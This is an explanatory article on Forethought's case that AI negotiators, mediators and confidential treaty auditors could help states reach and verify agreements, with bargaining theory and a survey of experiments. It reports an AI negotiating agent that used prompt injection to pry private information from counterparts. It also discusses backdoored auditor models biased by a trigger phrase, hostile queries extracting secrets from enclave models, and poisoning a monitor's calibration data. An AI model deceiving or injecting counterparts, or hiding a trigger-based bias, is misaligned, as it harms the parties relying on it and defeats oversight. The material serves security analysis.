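# Forethought's case that AI coordination tools could help states reach agreements

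## What is Forethought's case, and which failures of agreement is it meant to fix?

AI coordination tools use AI to help parties with differing interests find, make and keep agreements. A simple tool might interview committee members separately and draft a text they can all accept. More ambitious ones would negotiate on behalf of governments, or inspect a rival's weapons programme without revealing its secrets. Since 2025 Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, has argued that such tools could help states and AI companies reach agreements that now fail, and that people should build them early. The goal is existential security, which means that the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low.

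### The authors and the texts

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research consultant formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the original case in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published on 14 March 2025. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, released the same day, addresses objections, including the worry that speeding up AI applications might speed up AI in general. Vaintrob described more concretely what the tools might do in a podcast with Fin Moorhouse on 16 April.

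The fullest account of the designs came a year later, in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Forethought's page on Cotton-Barratt dates it to 5 April 2026 and lists Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar as co-authors with the original two. *Sketches* is more cautious than the 2025 paper, which covered the dangers of coordination tools in a single paragraph. It calls generic acceleration of the field "somewhat fraught", because companies can use the same tools to collude and small groups can use them to plot coups. It favours only carefully chosen designs, which is what "defense-favoured" means in the title.

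### The argument and its parts

Laid out as premises, the case runs roughly like this:

1. States and companies may race to build advanced AI even though every one of them would prefer a slower, more careful course.
2. Some failures of this sort come from the process of bargaining (what the parties can't reveal, can't check or have no time to explore) and not from opposed interests.
3. AI could repair parts of that process.
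4. People can bring the necessary tools forward by months, in some cases perhaps years, instead of waiting for the market to supply them.
5. Therefore people who work on existential risk should start on these tools now.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30 percent of people in the existential risk field should focus on AI applications today, and that more than half might do so later. Vaintrob called the 30 percent "a loose number" on the podcast, and it covers much more than negotiation and treaties.

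The paper sorts the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see what is coming. Coordination-enabling applications help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted applications, such as automated AI safety research or monitoring for new pathogens, help carry out that response.

Forethought gives three examples of coordination tools. Automated negotiation tools would ease the shortage of time and attention in talks and could process confidential information. Automated treaty verification would let each party check that the others are complying, and sufficiently robust systems might even enforce some provisions. Structured transparency would let outsiders learn agreed facts from sensitive data while the rest stays hidden, so a monitor would not have to watch everything everyone does to establish that nobody is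 building a certain weapon.

Commitment devices, which penalize or prevent breaking a promise or backing down from a threat, appear in the paper mainly as a danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear a race to extort opponents through credible threats, and that humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. A month later, on the podcast, Vaintrob named "some forms of commitment technology" among the useful coordination applications, though she added that there were downsides. The paper doesn't clearly separate useful devices from dangerous ones either, since an AI system with the power to enforce a treaty is itself a commitment device.

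Forethought's case depends heavily on the claim that the bargaining process is to blame when states fail to agree. If rivals race because their interests conflict, a better negotiator would do little to help them. The paper supports the claim with a sentence or two per tool. International relations theory explains much more fully why parties miss deals they would all prefer, and it can be used to check which tool addresses which problem.

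### Fearon's bargaining model

War is wasteful because both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from doing so, assuming that leaders on both sides are rational and that each state acts as a single decision-maker.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, which they can split in any proportion. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both do better than fighting if A gets more than 50 and B gets more than 30, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both.

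That interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. For a prize of size 1, it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are the two sides' costs. Its width is the sum of the costs, which is 20 in this example. A shift in power moves the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. This is why Fearon rejects the common explanation that states fight because they expect to gain by it. A strong state can expect to gain from war and still do better by accepting a generous settlement.

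The result holds if both sides accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know it, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. A deal then exists, and the puzzle is why states fail to find it or keep it.

### Private information

States know things about their own strength and aims that their rivals do not. If the costs are still 10 each, but A privately puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, then A holds out for 70 and B for 50. Those demands add up to 120, which is more than the 100 there is to divide.

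Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight can do the same damage even when both sides agree on the military balance. In the 0.6 example, suppose that A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight, and that A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would accept a demand of 70 in either case. It would accept a demand of 90 only if its costs are high, and would otherwise fight a war worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average. That is more than 70, so a rational A demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

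A can't find out whether B is ready to fight by asking, because B would say yes either way, and A knows this. Fearon therefore blames the incentive to misrepresent, not just ignorance. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such talk as "blustering". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

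The tool meant for this problem is a neutral mediator, an AI system that takes each side's confidential position and proposes deals without revealing it to the other side. This addresses half of Japan's problem, since Japan could have shown the mediator its plans without showing them to Russia. The other half, the incentive to exaggerate, is harder to address because a state that gains by exaggerating to its rival may also gain by exaggerating to the mediator. Forethought concedes that no design can fully remove that incentive without giving up many good deals.

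### Broken promises and indivisible prizes

Two states can go to war even when they have no secrets from each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

An advantage to striking first can create this situation. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks by surprise and 0.45 if B does. A settlement must then give A at least 65 to keep it from attacking and at most 55 to keep B from attacking, so no split can prevent both attacks. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. He thinks it more commonly narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes every other problem worse.

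He takes shifts in power more seriously. Suppose the two states divide the 100 afresh each year, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now and will be 0.8 from next year on. Once it is stronger, A can demand 81 a year and leave B with 19. The most A can offer B today is the whole 100 for this year. With 19 a year after that, peace is worth 271 to B, while attacking at once is worth 390. So B attacks, even though a permanent 60–40 split would have been better for both than war, because A cannot bind itself to honour that split once it is stronger.

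Advanced AI could cause a shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong forum essay, applies Fearon's causes to advanced AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, with commitment problems as the larger contributor.

Forethought's answer here is treaty verification, which only partly solves the problem. In the example, B already knows what A will do, and a report next year that A has broken its word would come after the balance of power had shifted. Verification helps more when the treaty limits the source of the new strength. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to accept such limits, because they spare it an attack. Vaintrob gives a fitting case, in which a state wants to prove that it isn't using a massive stockpile of computing power for something both sides have ruled out, without revealing what it does use it for. An AI inspector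 could check, report yes or no, and then delete the data. If the parties can't limit the source of strength, they need enforcement or a commitment device, which are the tools that worry the authors most.

Fearon's remaining cause is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. If A must get either 100 or nothing, no available outcome falls between 50 and 70. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. A could take the throne and pay B 40. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For example, a lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance is better than war for both sides beforehand, but if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and would do better to fight, since war is still worth 30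 to it.

Negotiation tools could help with the side-payments by searching for packages that link many issues. But a negotiator, human or AI, can't make the loser of a lottery accept the result, so the parties again need enforcement.

### Limited time and many parties

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write that negotiations often miss the best outcome when time is short and many parties are involved. Fearon deliberately leaves out this cause. He assumes that states are perfectly rational and find any available deal without difficulty. He sets aside failures that come from how hard it is to think a problem through, which he classes as bounded rationality.

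A negotiation over ten issues with three options each allows 59,049 different packages, and twenty parties form 190 pairs, each with its own shared interests and disputes. Vaintrob observes that formal talks often get through only a few rounds of proposals, because each new draft requires more research and consultation, and that organisers sometimes limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. An AI delegate, a system that negotiates for one party, could try out far more proposals with its counterparts before submitting one to that party for approval.

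This match between problem and tool requires the least from the technology, because it can work without a solution to lying or an outside enforcer. It may also matter least in a standoff between two great powers over a single issue, where both sides can probably already see the outline of a deal but distrust keeps them from reaching it.

### When there is no deal to find

A tool can help parties reach or keep a deal only if the bargaining range isn't empty, meaning that at least one possible deal is better for every party than no deal. A mediator can then find a deal that the parties have overlooked, and an enforcer can hold them to it.

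In Fearon's model the range is never empty, because both sides always lose something by fighting. That may not be true of an AI race. Suppose the original example is about racing instead of war, and A's government thinks the dangers are exaggerated and expects the race to bring it a net benefit of 15 in new industry and prestige. A now wants at least 75, but B, which still expects to lose 10 by racing, will concede no more than 70. One government's enthusiasm for racing can therefore empty the range, even if that government is neither irrational nor misinformed about the other.

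If that government is wrong about the dangers, better forecasts might change its mind and open a bargaining range. This is one reason Forethought discusses forecasting tools alongside coordination tools. It hopes that trusted forecasts could bring rivals' expectations closer together. If the government is right, or simply cares less about the risk than others do, the premise that everyone would prefer caution is false for this race. Forethought allows for this possibility in its 2026 article, which predicts that better coordination would make it much more likely that developers can choose caution, "assuming that is the collectively-rational response".

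## How would AI negotiators find deals that diplomats miss?

Forethought's design for automated negotiation puts a neutral mediator between the parties' AI delegates. This design has a fair chance of finding deals that nobody has had time to find, but a 1983 theorem limits what any mediator can do when each side hides what it would accept.

### From private instructions to a joint proposal

If a government wanted an agreement with a rival on military uses of AI, its AI delegate would begin by reading the relevant documents and asking officials about anything unclear, such as whether they would accept weaker inspections in return for an earlier start. It would use the answers to model what the government wants, then estimate how the rival will bargain and choose a strategy.

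The delegates exchange proposals through the mediator, which may also question the governments directly. The mediator searches for packages that all sides would like and sends them to the delegates. When a delegate can't confidently answer an important question, it asks its own officials. Eventually the delegate brings them a proposal and explains the trade-offs and why getting more would be hard, and the officials approve or reject it.

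Forethought proposes training the delegate to get results that the party it represents considers good. The mediator would be trained to reach outcomes that are fair to everyone, while giving the parties as little reason as possible to mislead it. A trusted third party could run the mediator in ordinary cases. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests transparent code and cryptographic security, so rivals wouldn't need to agree on an operator they both trust.

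### More rounds, more parties, more issues

Moorhouse suggested on the podcast that the AI delegates' extra rounds of negotiation would have much the same effect as shutting every interested member of Congress in a room for two months to work on a single bill. The extra rounds would also make it easier to include more parties.

Vaintrob adds that negotiations tend to go better when they cover more issues, because the parties care about different things. Suppose that accepting inspections would leave state A 2 points worse off and state B 6 points better off, while supplying advanced chips would leave B 3 points worse off and A 5 points better off. Neither state would make its concession alone, but if they trade the two, each gains 3 points overall. Any diplomat would see this with two issues, but with forty issues and a dozen governments, the useful trades may involve four or five parties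 at once, and people could easily miss them.

Long packages are also harder for people to check. Vaintrob expects each representative's system to explain how the deal affects their priorities and what their constituents will think of it. Representatives would then decide whether to approve the deal based largely on an explanation from the system that negotiated it.

### What confidentiality can't fix

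Moorhouse gave the example of two nuclear-armed states discussing disarmament. A state that seems too willing to give up weapons is in a weaker position if the talks fail, so both states posture, which can prevent an agreement. A mediator that keeps secrets would remove this danger, but the states would still be tempted to exaggerate to get better terms.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied this problem in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, using the sale of one indivisible object by one seller to one buyer. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's value as an independent random draw from a known, continuous range. The two ranges overlap, and both sides care only about their expected gains. Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the object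 changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The result also covers AI mediators. Every bargaining process, however many rounds it takes, has an equivalent in which both sides confidentially report their values to a broker, who works out what they would have done and imposes the same outcome. So if no confidential broker can achieve full efficiency, no exchange of proposals between delegates can either.

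Suppose state B offers to pay state A to limit A's missiles. The limit would cost A between nothing and $1 billion, and it is worth between nothing and $1 billion to B. Every figure in each range is equally likely, and each state knows only its own figure.

With full information, A and B would agree whenever B's value exceeded A's cost. That happens half the time, and the average gap is then a third of a billion dollars, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of a billion, or about $167 million. A mediator could get honest reports under this rule by charging B only A's reported cost and paying A B's full reported value, since neither side could then improve its price by lying. But the mediator would have to cover the difference between the two payments on every deal, and the expected subsidy is also about $167 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

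Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least $250 million. A positive gap of *d* billion dollars has probability density 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1. This equals 9/64 of a billion dollars, or about $141 million, which is 84 percent of the expected gain with full information.

A simple procedure reaches this maximum, so in this setting no AI mediator, however capable, could do better on average. Each state seals a price in an envelope, and if B's offer is at least as high as A's demand, they settle halfway between. Say the limit would cost A $400 million and is worth $600 million to B. A payment of $500 million would leave each better off by $100 million. In equilibrium, though, A demands two-thirds of its cost plus $250 million, which is $517 million, and B offers two-thirds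 of its value plus $83 million, which is $483 million. The deal fails because B's offer is lower than A's demand.

The states now agree 28 percent of the time instead of 50, so about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail. Only 16 percent of the gains are lost, because the deals that fail are the ones worth least to the two signatories. But an arms limit also matters to everyone else, and a treaty that is barely worth signing for A and B could be very valuable to their neighbours, who might then have reason to pay the subsidy.

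The 84 percent figure assumes that all values are equally likely. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best unsubsidised procedure always keeps at least half of the full-information gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

### Ways around the theorem

The mediator could also check the claims as well as keep them secret. If it could confirm both figures in the missile example, it could propose $500 million. In principle, confirming one would be enough. If it knew that the limit would cost A $400 million, it could set the price slightly above that, and B would accept whenever the limit was worth more to it than the price. But B would then get nearly all of the gain, so A would have little reason to let the mediator check its figure. An AI auditor might find the cost of dismantling a missile force in budgets and engineering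 plans, but it would be much harder to check how much a government fears its rival, which isn't in such records.

Forethought accepts that states will still have some incentive to mislead the mediator, but hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, gains little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. In an online discussion of the article, a reader asked why designers shouldn't simply make honesty the best strategy and accept the missed deals, if the loss is unavoidable. In the example, the mediator would then know about the $200 million gap and still not propose a deal. A human mediator would find it hard to stay quiet, but fixed, open code might manage it. That would be a real advantage for an AI mediator, provided the two states didn't reopen the talks without it.

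One reply from Forethought's side was that the theorem assumes perfectly rational players. If the best lie depends on details that real negotiators can't calculate, they may not exploit the system much, though the respondent acknowledged that this might not work out. The reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because Forethought wants delegates that model the negotiation and choose strategies to get the most for their principals. A good delegate would be much better than a diplomat at calculating when to shade the truth.

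Forethought's side also suggested that reputation, repeated dealing and bringing in more parties and issues could help, but admitted that it had no theorem to cite. The hope is reasonable, though theory doesn't yet support it. Repeated dealing helps if lies are eventually discovered. A supplier that exaggerates its costs may lose later contracts, but nobody may ever learn the least a government would have accepted in exchange for a missile limit. On adding issues, Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done only limited work on negotiations that combine several issues, payments and private information about each issue.

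Another suggestion was that the losses are small in practice. The reader objected that the supporting paper assumed only a few possible values on each side, an assumption that can eliminate the losses entirely. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side gains by lying. If every value in between is also possible, even with a tiny probability, full efficiency is again impossible.

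### What the experiments found

The best-known test of an AI mediator comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system called the Habermas Machine, trained to draft statements that a group could endorse. It collected people's opinions on social and political questions, wrote a statement, and revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those that human mediators wrote, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people merely shared their opinions. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, reports that the machine took seconds where human mediators needed several minutes. The study is good evidence that AI can draft common positions, but it did not involve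 bargaining. The participants had no secret minimum terms to protect, and endorsing a statement committed them to nothing.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real negotiation. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips over nine turns, without knowing what the chips were worth to the other players. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of optional AI help. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" acted for the player, who could not veto or change what it did. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

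Groups without AI earned 54 percent of the maximum possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, while the advisor added 0.6 and the coach 2.6, neither distinguishable from zero. The delegate result is suggestive at best, because its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The advisor and coach were also at a disadvantage, because the model took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn to respond.

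The researchers attribute this to people diluting the AI's proposals. Advisor users changed 29 percent of the offers they requested, more often making them smaller than larger, and only 31 percent of coach users revised their offers after feedback. Yet 44 percent of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19 percent the delegate. This is awkward for Forethought, because its design keeps human approval and the delegate, the most successful version, worked without it. Approving one finished package may do less harm than editing every offer. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a short window for vetoes, but they did not test one. A government would hardly accept less than a veto over decisions about its own security.

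The largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025), ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Contestants from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions, and the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall, while dominant agents were good at claiming value but more prone to deadlock. Long conversations were also associated with deadlock. This is a reason not to assume that more talk brings agreement, but it doesn't refute the argument for more rounds, since difficult negotiations probably last longer anyway. The study compared AI agents only with each other, so it can't show that they find deals people would miss.

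For diplomacy, the most worrying finding in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* is that an agent among the best at claiming value used prompt injection to try to get its counterparts to reveal private information. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other side's model will follow them. A rival's intelligence service would have every reason to try this on a government's AI delegate, which would know the worst terms the government would accept. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation "isn't possible today".

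### From office trades to diplomacy

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for the company's staff. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted, their target prices and how they would like their agents to bargain, which is much like Forethought's first step. Afterwards, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. Two of the four parallel runs mixed a stronger and a weaker model, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the difference in capability affected the outcomes. This may matter little when people trade personal belongings, but a state that suspects its rival has the better AI negotiator has a good reason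 to stick with human diplomats.

Diplomats have tried less ambitious tools. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn and used AI to set priorities, find overlooked perspectives and combine their input. Climate talks suit this kind of help because they can pack more than 120 agenda items into a few days and involve over 100,000 pages of documents. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that coordination time fell by 60 percent and that 91 percent of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed. These results are impressive, but they come from feedback after the sessions, with no comparison group, and the piece was written by the people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the trial. The negotiators were also preparing their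 positions and looking for common ground, rather than bargaining through AI delegates against governments they distrusted.

Forethought's authors have not built a prototype. One of them explained that a simple version would mostly test whether current models are already good enough with little extra engineering, and that others might be better placed to build one. Some participants in a fellowship that two of the authors helped run did make prototypes. The article proposes starting with low-stakes decisions, such as where to set an office thermostat. That is a sensible way to find practical faults, but people arguing over a thermostat have little reason to hack each other's delegates, so a successful pilot would show little about how secure the delegates would be between rival states.

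### Lying counterparts and shared faults

Another reader worried that honest delegates would lose to dishonest people. A delegate that verifiably tells the truth and keeps its word could face a human who exaggerates, withholds information and later breaks the deal. Early adopters would then be at a disadvantage, so either nobody would adopt delegates or people would corrupt them to compete.

One author said that delegates need not be required to be honest at first, and that even an honest delegate could withhold information. The author also thought honesty might eventually serve the party it represents better. A delegate can build a reputation for trustworthiness that an individual can't match, because others rarely see enough of one person's dealings to judge.

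This is a good answer for commerce, where the same delegate might close thousands of deals that others can examine, but a weaker one for states. A government would probably want its own delegate, which rivals could not inspect and which might negotiate only a handful of major treaties. Even an honest delegate will unknowingly repeat a falsehood if its government's officials mislead it about what they would accept.

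Another objection is that many negotiators may share one model's faults. If Claude handles a certain kind of conflict badly or favours certain positions, every delegate and mediator built on Claude may do the same. Rival great powers would probably use different models for their delegates, but both would have to rely on the same mediator, and a slight bias in it could skew every proposal without either side noticing. In reply to a related worry about misaligned systems, one author suggested running older, cheaper models in parallel and investigating wherever their results differ. This would work best against shared faults if the models came from different developers, because an older version of the same model may well have the same bias.

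## How could AI check a treaty, and could it make promises binding?

A state may be willing to prove that it is keeping an agreement but still refuse to admit inspectors, because anyone who sees enough to confirm compliance will probably see its secrets too. This dilemma is acute for AI because data centres hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and users' data. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), avoiding leaks that endanger security has historically been crucial to international verification, and protecting trade secrets has mattered too, though less. Forethought proposes confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor examines the secrets and reports only its conclusions.

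### How a confidential inspection would work

Take Vaintrob's example of the state with a stockpile of computing power, and suppose the banned use is training any model above a certain size. Under Forethought's design, the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The two states choose an auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run in the past six months exceeded the limit.
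2. The inspected state opens all its relevant records to the auditor, from job logs to electricity bills.
3. The auditor works out what evidence a violation would leave, looks for it, and asks for anything that seems to be missing. If the site used more electricity than the declared work needs, it asks where the rest went.
4. Both states receive a report with the auditor's answers. The report also covers how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it.
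5. The auditor's servers delete the inspected state's data.

In Vaintrob's version, the suspicious state builds the auditor, and the inspected state checks afterwards that the system has kept none of the information it inspected. This makes the result easier for the suspicious state to believe, but the inspected state has to give a rival's software access to its secrets. A jointly chosen auditor spreads the risk more evenly, although each state must rely on a system it didn't build.

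Agreeing on the questions beforehand limits what the answers can reveal. A single yes or no reveals very little, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. The comments on access are harder to limit, because a rival would learn something just from reading that the auditor couldn't enter a certain building.

Both states have to trust five things, for different reasons:

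| What they must trust | What the suspicious state fears | What the inspected state fears |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It overlooks violations or favours the other side | It hints at secrets in its report |
| The code | A hidden rule skips certain files | A hidden rule copies files out |
| The hardware | The chip misreports which program it is running | Secrets leak through its timing or power use |
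| The input data | The records are forged or incomplete | The auditor asks for more than it needs |
| The deletion | Nobody can re-examine the evidence in a dispute | Copies survive |

### How reliable the auditor must be

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* on average. This value is negative once *p* exceeds 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent, so even a mediocre inspector could deter this state. But the threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating could bring a lead in AI worth 1,000, and the penalty were still 30, the inspector would have to catch about 97 percent of violations.

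False alarms are the other problem. If each inspection of an honest state has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, twelve independent inspections a year will produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 percent. Over ten years the probability rises to 70 percent. If one inspection in a hundred involves real cheating, and the auditor catches 90 percent of it, slightly more than half of all accusations will be false, which makes any one accusation hard to believe.

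To miss fewer violations, an auditor usually has to raise more false alarms. A treaty on advanced AI would need both errors to be rare, because one missed violation could be decisive and one false accusation could end the agreement. Forethought lists its six coordination designs roughly from most to least achievable, and it puts confidential monitoring last because it thinks the really useful versions may need to be very reliable. It suggests starting with legal audits, financial audits and supply chains, where a mistake would do much less harm.

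### Structured transparency at home

Confidential monitoring is one form of structured transparency, a term Forethought takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. Another form would help citizens check what their institutions tell them. Government departments would deposit operational records in a closed system. An AI would compare them with press releases, budgets and other public claims, and report any mismatches without releasing the records. Forethought motivates the idea with the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

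Forethought thinks today's models can do the basic comparison fairly reliably, and people could still review the most serious findings. Developers could test such a system on old cases whose internal documents are now public, such as the Enron emails, because investigators already know what it should find. But an institution that falsifies the records it deposits would be much harder to check, and a treaty auditor would have to assume that its subject might do this.

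### What researchers have built

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed using an AI model as a trusted third party. In one example, a regulator suspects a company of storing customers' data unsafely. The two agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and database but can output only "YES" or "NO". The model must retain nothing and be trustworthy and capable enough for the task, and both parties must be able to verify the controls on information flow. The researchers considered all of these requirements "only partially achievable" at the time.

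Most current designs run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that outside software can't read. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, so each side can check for itself which program will receive its data. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, this guarantee fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips.

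In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first working system of this kind. Hostile queries extracted protected details from the unmodified models 49 to 100 percent of the time. Training the models to resist such queries and adding a second model to check and reword the answers cut the rate to 4 percent or less. At 4 percent, a hundred independent attempts would still have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The models were also small, and every party had to trust the chip maker, which would be difficult for China if the chip came from Intel or Nvidia.

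The inspected state would also want to see exactly what leaves the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that, in a test, declared its investigation report before sending it. The text sent matched the declaration exactly and didn't repeat the secret.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Devices on every cable into a data centre compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspector.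 This would also ease the problem of deletion, because the evidence would survive without the inspector holding it.

If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. So 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If it falsifies only one in a million, the chance drops to 0.3 percent. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

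An inspector could also monitor the electricity that chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and built a detector from recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an inspector could ignore most false alarms by looking for many chips raising alarms together, but nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

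These methods all assume that the inspector knows where the data centre is, so even perfect audits of every declared site would miss a secret one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats the detection of undeclared sites as a critical challenge for agreements that restrict AI development.

States that wanted a treaty soon would have to rely heavily on human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start now, but the work is labour-intensive and they can't watch a site continuously. Human inspectors also bring back the original dilemma, because nobody can delete their memories of what they see.

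### What a proof can say about an auditor

AI has done more to make the code trustworthy than any of the other four things in the table. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026, in a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude produced machine-checked proofs of security properties in 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. They suit rivals particularly well because a simple program can check every step, so a government could accept a proof about an auditor's code without trusting the AI that wrote the proof.

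The proofs show only that test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. They would not rule out a flaw that someone had built into the physical chip.

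Similar methods might show that an auditor's software can output only "YES" or "NO", or that it overwrites every file it has read. Engineers can state those properties exactly, but nobody can yet write a formula for "answers YES exactly when the state has broken the treaty", so the model's judgment can't be proved correct in the same way. Even with flawless software, the model could resolve unclear evidence in one country's favor. Rivals could test the model on cases with known answers, but one with a hidden bias might pass every test and show the bias only when a particular phrase appeared in the records.

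### Forged evidence and disputed meanings

In the online discussion of Forethought's article, a reader objected that generative AI makes plausible evidence easy to fabricate. An auditor that worked from documents might certify forgeries. One of the authors replied that this was "basically the reason" for considering confidential monitoring the most technically challenging of the designs. The author was almost certainly Cotton-Barratt, since the same person later linked to their own story in *Strange Cities*, Cotton-Barratt's newsletter.

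He answered that the auditor should investigate actively instead of only reading what it receives, which might require internet access and robots with cameras. The whole scene could still be fake, but he thought it "vastly harder" to build a fake world that would survive exploration and consistency checks. This is convincing up to a point, since a state can easily forge a job log but would find it much harder to make the log agree with the electricity use, the heat from the cooling system, the network hashes and the engineers' accounts. One of Forethought's suggested first projects is a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeits, so developers can measure how often it succeeds.

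But a forger may need to corrupt only one well-chosen part of the evidence. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into the recordings used to set a detector's alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, and it still caught ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training didn't expose the fault. An inspected state would control the building when inspectors made those recordings, and could have years to prepare.

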